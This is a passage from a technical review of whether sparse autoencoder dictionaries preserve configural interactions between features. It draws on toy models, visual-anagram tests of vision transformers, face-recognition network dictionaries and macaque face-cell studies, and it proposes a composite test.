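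The same trade-off applies to the network's own representations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares ways of encoding coloured shapes. With one neuron for each colour-shape pair, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. It can't do this with separate neurons for colours and shapes, because the desired responses of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a contrast of 2, and the best additive fit is 0.5 for all four. The separate code needs fewer neurons, though, and is much easier to interpret. Olah also warns that a linear probe would find "red" in the pair code, although that code doesn't represent red separately from shape.

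### Matrices, tensors and references across tokens

A network may not need a separate direction for every combination of features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys other ways of combining feature vectors, beginning with the limits of a plain sum, which gives a duck on a capybara the same representation as a capybara on a duck. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the same problem with fruit. If a network adds up colours and shapes, a red apple beside a green pear gets the same representation as a green apple beside a red pear.

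One remedy is to mark each item's role with a matrix. If x and y are the vectors for the two items, the network stores

r = M₁x + M₂y

If M₁ and M₂ are random rotations, the features of x and y point in nearly orthogonal directions, so a later layer can read them separately. Attention does something similar, because each head applies its own matrix to the information it moves.

This code records which item has which role, but it is still additive, so its contrast is zero. A weighted sum can indicate whether the item in role 1 is red, but in the fruit scene it can't indicate whether the apple is red if the apple might have either role, because the correct answers again follow the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1. The code also complicates the dictionary, because an SAE would probably learn two atoms for each feature, one per role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The best direction for detecting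 toxic text, for example, might then differ from the best direction for suppressing it.

Another remedy multiplies the vectors. The outer product xyᵀ, a simple kind of tensor, is a table containing every entry of x times every entry of y. Replacing x with x′ and y with y′ gives a contrast of

(x − x′)(y − y′)ᵀ

which is nonzero whenever both items change, so this code is configural. Its drawback is size. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a table of a million, and practical versions have to compress it. For a dictionary, m features become m² potential ones. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a dictionary to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. A decoder with product terms might express such combinations without an atom for each. The evidence that real networks use tensor codes is mixed: the survey cites largely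 negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and some positive signs for recurrent networks.

The network can also leave two items on separate tokens and link them by reference. One token might carry the position of the other, like a pointer in a computer program, or both might carry the same identifier. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of identifiers in language models, where two tokens belong together if a certain matrix maps them to nearly the same vector. Identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, so long as different ones are far apart. A dictionary applied to one token at a time might then reveal nothing meaningful, because the relation lies in the match between tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors instead. They describe their arguments about what dictionaries would miss as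 conjectural.

### Toy models in which SAEs learn combinations

An experiment parallels Till's argument that the sparsity penalty favours latents for common combinations. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built data in which every input had one of two features from one set and one of two from another, like two colours and two shapes. All four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other.

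An SAE trained on these activations should ideally learn the four directions along the axes, but the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to colour-shape pairs and incur a lower penalty. When the two strengths always matched, only one of five SAEs found even a single true feature. The tendency to learn pairs was even clearer when the strengths were independent. Even when 75 per cent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, some SAEs still learned pairs, and no choice of learning rate or penalty reliably prevented this.

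Each activation in this toy network is constructed by adding a colour vector and a shape vector, so the activations' contrast is zero. The SAE's encoder introduces the interaction. For example, an encoder unit can receive 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the four colour-shape combinations, which is additive, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 0 and 0.

In a real network, the direction of a conjunction latent's atom can help indicate whether the interaction came from the network or the SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Leask and colleagues showing that a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent. If the atom for "red triangle" is the sum of a red direction and a triangle direction, it may only be shorthand for the two. A large component that neither direction explains would be better evidence of an interaction.

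It is unclear how often this happens in large dictionaries. With two colours and two shapes, there are as many pairs as features. With 20 of each, there are 400 pairs but only 40 features, and each pair is much rarer than its parts. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features once the pairs are rare enough.

### Is everything a feature?

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) argues against relying on the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis together with the assumption that each direction has a single, interpretable meaning. Some AI safety proposals seem to require both, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Smith, who works on SAEs at Google DeepMind, accepts the weak version of the hypothesis and objects only to treating a catalogue of features as a complete account.

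Part of the objection is that a larger dictionary may be a worse one. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six atoms describe it properly, but a wide SAE might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Smith also thinks that some knowledge may be tacit, with no explicit representation. A chess program might move knights correctly because of many small heuristics, without a latent for the rule. AlphaZero, which relies partly on search, may choose a move for reasons that are not recorded in any one place.

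The most important objection for configural computation is that finding a latent shows how the network stores a result but not how it computes that result. A latent for Arabic text, for example, might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar. As with the threshold and the product, the latent alone doesn't show which.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best defence of the hypothesis in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, although they don't present it as a reply to Smith. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a large set. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms. In their informal example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk coins the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until a tree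 appears alone. Describing the tree then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", instead of just "tree".

They also prove that a dictionary should recover more of the true atoms as it grows, starting with the most common. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different sets of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the atoms matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, a standard way of finding directions in data.

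If this theory is right, a growing dictionary should settle on Smith's six atoms rather than the nine. Dorrell concludes nearly the opposite, that a wide enough dictionary keeps splitting until each ray of data has its own latent. Peng and colleagues assume that training limits the number of active latents, while Dorrell assumes that it penalises their total activity, and that penalty is always lower for a merged atom. The toy experiments used Dorrell's kind of penalty. They also fall outside the theory of Peng and colleagues because it requires small sets of atoms to be linearly independent, and four atoms in two dimensions can't be.

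Another argument for additive codes comes from generalisation. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider vision models whose embeddings let simple linear classifiers recognise familiar properties in new combinations. For properties with two values each, they prove that each embedding must be a sum of one vector per property, under standard training and if the classifiers agree whichever valid training set is used. With such a code, by their formula for the smallest sufficient training set, 96 well-chosen faces could be enough to cover all 3.2 million in the earlier example.

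Real models only partly fit this description. Across three families of vision models, such sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in the relevant directions, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models that fitted better also generalised better. The unexplained variance could include interactions.

These results make a reasonable case that dictionaries can recover features that combine freely, but configural features do not combine freely. A feature for A with B occurs only when both A and B do, while the main theorem of Peng and colleagues requires each feature to appear sometimes without each of the others. They extend the theorem to features that always occur with one broader "parent", but a conjunction has at least two parents. Uselis and colleagues explicitly leave out how properties bind to objects and how objects relate in space. Neither defence addresses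 the Arabic objection, because the computation behind a latent can remain unexplained even when the latent is perfectly stable.

### A composite test for dictionaries

The composite task from face research suggests a direct test of whether a dictionary preserves a configural response. The design below is a new proposal, and no study on arXiv appears to have run it on a sparse dictionary.

*Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing* (2014) reports that single neurons in a vision model showed a composite effect when their tuning was broad but not when it was narrow. *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry of monkey face* (2015) also reports composite and inversion effects in a model's units. Neither experiment involved a sparse dictionary.

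Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) come closest in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, because they apply the interaction contrast to SAE latents. For each prompt, they removed the contributions of random subsets of the 16 most active latents, kept the rest of the activation fixed, and measured how a language model's behaviour changed. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the best additive account of the latents' effects typically left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained. This rose to 12 per cent when they rotated the latents' directions within the same space. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task. Their method tests whether the effects of latents add up in later layers, whereas the composite test changes the stimulus to check whether the latents preserve an interaction between its parts.

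The experimenter shows the network all four composites of two top halves and two bottom halves, and records the activation x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error x − x̂ for each. Each pixel belongs to only one half, so the contrast of the images themselves is zero, and any contrast in x must come from the network's own computation. Because the contrast is a sum of differences, it also divides exactly:

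contrast of x = contrast of x̂ + contrast of the error

Applied to the responses from the start of this section, where a single number stands in for the activation vector, the possible outcomes include these:

| Outcome | Original | Reconstruction | Error | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction preserved | 9, 3, 4, 2 | 9, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 = 4 + 0 |
| Interaction lost | 9, 3, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 5, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 4 = 0 + 4 |
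| Interaction added by the dictionary | 5, 3, 4, 2 | 6, 2, 3, 3 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 = 4 − 4 |

In a real network, the contrasts are vectors. A convenient summary is the dot product of the reconstruction's contrast with the original's, divided by the squared length of the original's. This ratio is 1 if the dictionary preserves the interaction and 0 if the interaction is lost. It means little when the original contrast is close to zero, so the lengths of all three vectors need reporting too.

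A nonzero contrast can arise without face-like processing. Many ordinary steps in a network are nonlinear, including the normalisation that rescales each activation vector by its overall size, and the edge where the halves meet can create shapes that depend on both. The experimenter should repeat the test with misaligned halves and with inverted composites. Inversion keeps the same halves and edge, so a larger contrast for upright, aligned faces than for these controls would be much more convincing than a contrast in the upright, aligned condition alone.

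A dictionary might also reconstruct composites badly because they are unusual images. Dorrell found that the GPT-2 SAE began to break the optimality conditions when applied to computer code or to French and German text. Comparing the ordinary reconstruction error across conditions would help distinguish a general reconstruction failure from a specific loss of the interaction.

If the reconstruction preserves the contrast, the next step is to replace x with x̂ and check whether the network's later response to the top half still depends on the bottom half in the same way. Calculating the contrast of each latent shows whether the interaction is in a single conjunction latent or spread across many. Explaining how those latents came to depend on both halves would still require tracing the computation in earlier layers.

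## Vision networks that recognise objects and faces by arrangement

A dictionary can lose a configural computation only if the network performs one. Some image classifiers rely almost entirely on local texture, such as fur or wrinkled skin. Others also use the arrangement of an object's parts, and networks trained to identify people show some of the effects found in human face recognition.

### Two animals from the same pieces

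The usual test for reliance on texture shows a network the shape of one thing filled with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People identify these images by shape about 95 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), classifies them by texture 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that this measure is relative, because a network's shape score rises both when it gets better at recognising shape and when it gets worse at recognising texture.

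They tested models on visual anagrams instead. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another. They made the pieces with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the picture as if it showed a wolf, for example, and the noise in the rearranged picture as if it showed an elephant. The procedure then put the second estimate back in the original order and combined it with the first, so the pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

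The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of anagrams for which a model names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing succeeds once in 81 tries, or 1.2 per cent of the time. A model that added up evidence from the pieces without regard to their positions would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 anagrams, including these:

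| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel window | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel window | Labelled images | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel window | Labelled images | 41.4% | 2.8% |

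SigLIP and the supervised vision transformer (ViT) are about equally accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, yet SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 anagrams and the supervised ViT solved 17. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses arrangement. The comparison doesn't show which aspect of training made the difference, since the two models learned from different data. They also answered differently, SigLIP by matching pictures to text prompts and the supervised ViT by using a trained classifier.

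The supervised transformer is also sensitive to arrangement, because guessing would have solved only about one anagram. If a model's successes on the two pictures in an anagram were independent, the transformer's score of 23.6 per cent would mean that it named 49 per cent of single pictures correctly, and SigLIP's score would mean 88 per cent. Part of the gap between the two models may come from the style of the pictures, which imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background. The models' accuracy on ordinary paintings in the same style would show how much.

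Three training methods hardly changed the Configural Shape Score, though they make networks favour shape over texture in the older test. One of them trains a network on pictures with altered textures. Across all 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable.

The BagNets in the table are a control for a possible shortcut. Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might use these edges to identify the animal. A BagNet combines evidence from small windows that can straddle such an edge, but it can't relate distant parts of the picture. All three BagNets scored close to chance, which makes the shortcut unlikely, although a more capable network might extract more information from the edges. Doshi and colleagues also mention rotating the pieces as well as moving them, and rotation would change how a piece looks on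 its own. If that were enough to identify the animals, the BagNets should have done better.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the parts interact. A model could simply add points for a pointed shape at the top left to points for a dark shape at the bottom right. Each piece's effect would then depend on its own position but not on the other pieces, so the interaction contrast for any two pieces would be zero. A fixed template like this would probably work poorly for animals in varied poses, but ruling it out requires looking inside the network.

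### Cutting off distant patches

In a vision transformer, image patches can influence each other's representations only through attention. To find where this happens in DINOv2, which divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention only in a chosen layer. Each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it in the "attend inside" condition, and only from patches further away in the "attend outside" condition. The class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, could always attend to everything.

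Each piece of an anagram is about four and a half patches wide, so a patch restricted to its near neighbours gets little information from outside its own piece. This restriction lowered the Configural Shape Score sharply in the middle layers and less in the early and late ones. Removing the near neighbours instead changed the score little at any depth. In the supervised transformer, removing distant patches lowered the score less.

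Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's performance. However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so "attend inside" removes at least 243 of the 256 patches, while "attend outside" removes at most 13. The number of patches could matter more than their distance. Letting each patch attend to 13 distant patches chosen at random would test this. The finding about the middle layers is more secure, because the same restriction removes the same patches at every depth.

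A comparison of whole-image representations also points to a change partway through the network. Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly a model represented the two pictures in three kinds of pair: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, which scored as high as SigLIP, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7 per cent, pictures with the same pieces were still the most similar in the final layer.

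*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* offers a more detailed account of what changes in the middle layers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) divides each patch's activation into three terms:

activation = layer average + position term + content term

The position term is the average activation at a given location across many images, minus the layer average. The content term is the remainder. In DINOv2, the position terms kept the layout of a two-dimensional grid through all 12 layers, while the content terms changed steadily with depth. In a supervised transformer, the grid had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, and the content terms changed much less. The proposed interpretation is that the supervised network slightly sharpens its representation of an eye, whereas DINOv2 comes to represent the eye as part of a face.

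This interpretation fits the masking results, but it rests on correlations between layers in only two models. The content term is also a remainder, so it includes any interaction between content and position. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to high-scoring models in general and reports that removing context in the middle layers makes the score collapse, but it is a conference abstract and gives few details.

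### A new nose changes the eyes

The most direct evidence about faces also comes from a conference abstract. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, altered the nose in a face and recorded the network's representation of each patch before and after the change. The overall representation of the person's identity could shift because the nose patches contained new information, or because the new nose altered the representation of neighbouring parts. Recording each patch separately let them measure the second effect alone.

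The changes in neighbouring parts were enough to shift the represented identity in transformers trained to identify faces, but not in those trained on objects. Saha and colleagues call this effect contextual enrichment of parts. It fell dramatically when the faces were upside down, although the abstract gives no figures. As in the composite and part-whole tasks, the eyes stay the same while their surroundings change.

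Contextual enrichment need not be configural. If attention only copies a description of the nose into the eye patch, a new nose changes the patch by the same amount whichever eye is there, and the interaction contrast is zero. Testing for an interaction would require changing the eye as well and recording the same patch for all four combinations of eye and nose. The effect is weaker in inverted faces, so it depends on the face's orientation, but an additive copying process that had learned which positions to copy from in upright faces could also fail on inverted ones.

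### Arrangement as a learned strategy

Training on faces may encourage a network to use arrangement because, as Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) suggest in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, arrangement is a more reliable cue when objects appear at different sizes and angles. They trained networks on patterns of four handwritten letters, which differed only in their letters in the local task and only in their layout in the configural task. The networks had to match a rotated or shrunken pattern to one of four candidates from categories they had not seen in training.

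Networks could learn to tell patterns apart by either their letters or their layout. When the training patterns differed in both, the networks later did much better on patterns that differed only in layout than on patterns that differed only in letters. In ResNet-50, neurons in early layers responded mostly to particular letters, and those in later layers responded increasingly to layouts. Networks with feedback connections showed no greater preference for layout than those without, so a single pass through the layers is enough to produce the preference.

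Swapping in unfamiliar letters did not hurt performance on the configural task, so the networks had apparently learned the letters' positions regardless of their identity. This sensitivity to arrangement is different from the kind in which a nose changes how a network represents an eye.

Jang and colleagues then tested networks on computer-generated faces that differed either in their parts or in the positions of those parts. Networks trained on photographs of faces were better at telling faces apart when the positions differed than when the parts did. Networks trained on ImageNet didn't show this advantage on the same pictures, so it can't be only because the changes in position were easier to see.

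In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women, either moving the eyes or mouth or replacing them with someone else's. In two face-trained networks, moving a part changed the final representation more than replacing it did. Moving parts also changed the pixels more, but this did not account for the whole difference. The distance between faces with different arrangements grew from the pixels to the final representation, while the distance between faces with different parts stayed about the same.

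Pixel distances and distances between network representations are not on a common scale, so growth in one means little alone. Comparing the two types is more informative, and the comparison favours arrangement in both networks. A common problem with these edits is that moving the eyes or mouth also alters the skin around them.

### Inversion and Thatcher effects in networks

Experience with upright faces is enough to produce an inversion effect. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks of the same design on 2 to 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 pictures of each, then tested whether the networks could tell if two new pictures showed the same person. With more training, performance on upright faces kept improving, while performance on inverted faces plateaued at a low level. Saha and colleagues likewise found an inversion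 effect in all four of their face-trained networks and in none of the three others.

Some inversion effects may arise without training on faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to tell faces from objects. Inverting the faces lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while inverting objects did not lower it. However, the task was to detect faces, whereas Saha and colleagues tested face identification. The retrained layer had also learned from mostly upright faces, so it may have introduced some of the effect.

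As with people, an inversion effect does not show that a network uses arrangement, because the parts are upside down too. The Thatcher effect can provide better evidence if researchers measure it by distance. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, defined a Thatcher index for each layer of a network:

(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

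Here d is the distance between the network's representations of a normal face and its Thatcherised version. If the distance is 3 when both faces are upright and 1 when both are inverted, the index is 0.5.

This measure avoids an objection to asking people whether a face looks grotesque, which is that checking each part separately would give the same result. The distance is always between a face with upright eyes and one with inverted eyes, whichever way up the faces are. A network that represented the parts separately and ignored their positions would therefore have the same distance in both orientations and an index of zero.

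In VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise people, the index rose steadily through the layers and stayed high. In VGG-16, which has a similar architecture but was trained on objects, it was positive in some later layers and slightly negative in the last two. An untrained version showed no effect. This is good evidence that face training makes the representation of the eyes and mouth depend on the face around them. However, inversion also moves the eyes to the bottom of the picture, so the effect could arise because the network might be more sensitive to eyes near the top.

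Networks trained on objects still differ from people in how they treat relations between parts. In *MindSet* (2026), Biscione, Montero and colleagues tested 15 networks on drawings in which either the relation between two parts changed or only their coordinates did. People notice changes in the relation much more easily, but the networks did not show this pattern. Some of the networks were transformers, so a transformer architecture alone does not guarantee human-like sensitivity to arrangement.

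### What a latent labelled "nose" may contain

An SAE latent in a vision network can depend on context even if the SAE processes every patch separately, because the SAE receives the network's activations rather than pixels. By the middle layers of a network such as DINOv2, the activation at a nose patch may already contain information about the eyes, the mouth and their positions. Researchers usually name a latent after the patches on which it is most active, so a latent labelled "nose" may also depend on the rest of the face.

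Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found latents in DINOv2 whose activation on one patch depends on what is elsewhere in the image. Their SAE has 32,000 latents, of which about eight are active on each patch, and it explains more than 88 per cent of the variance. For several ImageNet categories, including rabbits and foxes, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This activation disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so the latent was not simply detecting the background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" latents.

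In an idealised version, an "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits has a value of 1 on a background patch if there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image, and 0 otherwise, including on the rabbit itself. The contrast between the patch's own content and the rest of the image is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The latent is configural, although it would appear to respond to grass or sky on a map of where it is active.

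More precise labels would only partly solve this problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that a label for a whole image can't show whether a latent is active on the named object or on its surroundings, and uses object outlines instead. Outlines would expose an "Elsewhere" latent, but not one that is active only on noses and is much more active when particular eyes are above them.

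A dictionary can make a network seem to recognise a face by its parts even when the network uses their arrangement. Suppose the dictionary describes a face with latents labelled "eye", "nose" and "mouth", and their contributions add up to the correct identity. The arrangement of the face might already have determined how active each latent was. In that case, the configural computation happened before the dictionary was applied, and the labels do not show it.

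None of the face experiments above examined latents, so how often this happens for facial parts is an open question. Suppose a "nose" latent has a value of 5 on an upright face. To test the label, an experimenter could keep the pixels of the nose the same, replace the eyes, and measure the latent again at the same patch. If the value stays near 5 for many different eyes, and also when the rest of the face is misaligned, the label is probably accurate. If it falls to 2, the latent represents more than a nose, and changing the nose as well would show whether the effects of the two parts interact or merely add.

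## Feature dictionaries for faces and for continuous distances

Researchers who trained SAEs on face-recognition networks have checked whether the latents match attributes that people can name. The arrangement of facial features is harder to name. Distances such as eye spacing also vary continuously, while a dictionary has separate entries.

### Dictionaries for face-recognition networks

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a template, a vector that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, trained SAEs on the templates of four such networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Each template is a unit vector of 512 numbers. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with about 32 active at a time, and was trained on roughly 17 million templates.

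To find a latent for baldness, they used CLIP to score the training images against prompts such as "bald person" and "thick hair". They took the 1,024 highest-scoring and 1,024 lowest-scoring images and looked for latents that were active much more often on the first set. They kept a latent's label only if CLIP classed at least 80 per cent of the 10,000 images that activated it most as bald.

They then tested the label by editing templates. They added the latent's atom to a template at a chosen strength, rescaled the result to length 1, and turned it into a picture with a separate decoder. CLIP scored the picture using new prompts. At a strength of 0.4, the average baldness score rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network. For four other attributes, two decoders agreed on the direction of the change.

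The next table gives each method's largest gain in CLIP score and the cosine similarity between the original and edited templates. StyleCLIP edits the picture and computes a new template from the edited picture.

| Attribute | SCOUT: gain | SCOUT: similarity | StyleCLIP: gain | StyleCLIP: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Smiling | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
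| Eyeglasses | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| East Asian | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The gains are good evidence that the atoms carry these attributes. The similarities are less informative, because adding a vector of length 0.4 at right angles to a template of length 1 always gives a similarity of 0.93, whatever the vector stands for. The comparison also favours SCOUT, because its decoded pictures never went back through the face network, whereas StyleCLIP's did.

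Todorov and colleagues ran a stricter test of identity, trying every atom at a strength of 1. They set each network's threshold so that the network wrongly matched 1 per cent of pairs showing different people. Before editing, the networks failed to match 0.20 to 0.33 per cent of pairs showing the same person. With the most disruptive atom, the failure rate was only 0.63 to 0.73 per cent.

However, the edits start from the original template, not from the SAE's reconstruction, so they can't show whether the dictionary preserves identity. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals. At those values, roughly 31 to 41 per cent of a template's squared length is missing, and the missing part could include information about facial distances.

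Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, had earlier trained much larger dictionaries, with 65,536 latents, on two face-recognition networks. In a comparison by Todorov and colleagues, two of these SAEs reconstructed templates almost perfectly, but with 200 or 400 latents active at a time. Using so many latents makes the accuracy less impressive, because 400 directions can nearly span a 512-dimensional space.

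Rot and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the images that most activated each latent, and a latent counted as interpretable if they agreed on what the images had in common. The researchers planned two further checks. One removes an attribute such as glasses from a picture and measures whether the latent switches off while other latents stay the same. The other uses existing classifiers, for example to test whether a latent labelled "Infants" picks out young faces.

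In validation, neither study varied the distance between parts or crossed two versions of one part with two versions of another. The attributes that Todorov and colleagues discuss, such as baldness and eyeglasses, are all easy to name. The selection rules may also have removed some configural latents. Rot and colleagues rejected latents that were active for only one person, to avoid memorised training examples. Todorov and colleagues counted each person only once among a latent's top images. A latent for one person's whole face would probably fail both rules.

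### An additive code in monkey face cells

These gaps would matter less if a purely additive code were enough to identify faces. The best evidence that it might be comes from Chang and Tsao (2017), *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They recorded from macaque face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. They described each face as a point in a face space and found that each cell's firing rate depended on the face's position along a single axis.

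*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* explains how to build a face space of this kind with 50 dimensions. Researchers mark landmarks on many photographs. Twenty-five dimensions summarise how the landmarks' positions vary between faces, and 25 summarise appearance after warping every face to the average landmark positions. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the response of a cell as

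r = c·f + c₀

where f lists the face's coordinates, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. The response is therefore additive in the coordinates. Chang and Tsao could predict firing rates from the axes and precisely decode faces from the responses of many cells.

Such a code can represent some second-order relations without any interaction. For example, the horizontal distance between the eyes is the right eye's position minus the left eye's, which is a weighted sum. But the positions must already be available. Researchers supply them in the face space, whereas a brain or network must first find the eyes in the image, which takes non-additive steps. Some relations, such as eye spacing divided by face width, are non-additive even when the positions are known.

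Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected in a commentary to the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They pointed out that researchers had long known that face cells respond differently to different faces, and had already proposed that populations of cells encode identity. They disputed the novelty of the finding more than the claim that the code is linear.

In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) tested whether such cells respond to whole faces or to parts. They cut up photographs of ten monkeys and recombined the pieces, for example pairing every monkey's eyes with every monkey's mouth. Most of the 208 face-selective cells responded mainly to a single part. In one typical cell, the eyes explained 38 per cent of the variance in the response, the mouth 2 per cent and their interaction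 at most 2 per cent. This is evidence against a holistic interpretation of these cells and for additivity, since the interaction term measures the same kind of dependence as the interaction contrast. The experiment didn't test arrangement, because the parts always stayed in their usual places.

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* comes closer to testing arrangement, using pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. It reports that the face-like layout contributed at most 20 to 25 per cent of the cells' preference for these pictures. For people, the illusion depended mostly on the layout. The cells that look most additive may therefore not be the ones that explain human configural effects.

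The most serious challenge to a single fixed axis comes from Tsao's own group. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi and colleagues showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and fitted each cell with one axis for faces and another for objects. Just after a picture appeared, a cell's two axes pointed in similar directions. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis changed, and in 62 per cent of cells in one face area it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. Other objects did not cause this switch.

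The same feature can therefore raise a cell's response when it appears in an object and lower the response when it appears in a face. The response is configural across all images, even if it is nearly linear among faces. A dictionary trained only on faces, like the two above, would be unlikely to reveal this reversal in the feature's effect.

### When eye spacing becomes configural

Suppose a network has located both eyes, and we measure their positions from the middle of the face. Each eye can either stay in place or move outwards by one unit, which gives four combinations. The table shows two ways the network might represent the spacing between the eyes, and one latent that an SAE might learn.

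| Left eye, right eye | Spacing | Straight code | Curved code | Latent for medium spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 3 | 6 | 6 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| −3, 4 | 7 | 7 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| −4, 3 | 7 | 7 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| −4, 4 | 8 | 8 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0 | (−0.41, −0.41) | −2 |

In the straight code, activations move along a line as the spacing between the eyes grows, so the effects of the two eyes' positions add and the contrast is zero. In the curved code, activations follow a quarter of a circle, and the contrast is not zero. Only the curved code is therefore configural in the positions of the eyes, even though both codes represent the same distance.

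A network might use a curved code because this makes intermediate values easier to pick out. A weighted sum of a straight code can only rise or fall steadily with eye spacing. With the curved code, a later neuron with weights (0.71, 0.71) receives 0.71 for narrow eyes, 1 for medium ones and 0.71 for wide ones, so a threshold can isolate the medium case.

In the last column, the SAE itself can introduce the interaction, as in the toy experiments with colours and shapes, because the latent's contrast is nonzero even if the network's own code is linear. If the reconstruction is accurate, the contrasts of several such latents cancel when the decoder adds them. An experimenter should therefore check the contrast of the whole reconstruction before drawing conclusions from one latent.

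*A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* describes an earlier sparse-coding model, meant to explain the properties of monkey face cells, that did learn a unit sensitive to eye spacing. The unit preferred larger irises and eyes that were closer together. The test varied 19 properties of cartoon faces at random and averaged the responses for each value of one property. This averaging shows the preference for narrow spacing but hides any interaction with the other properties.

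### Spanning a curve or tiling it

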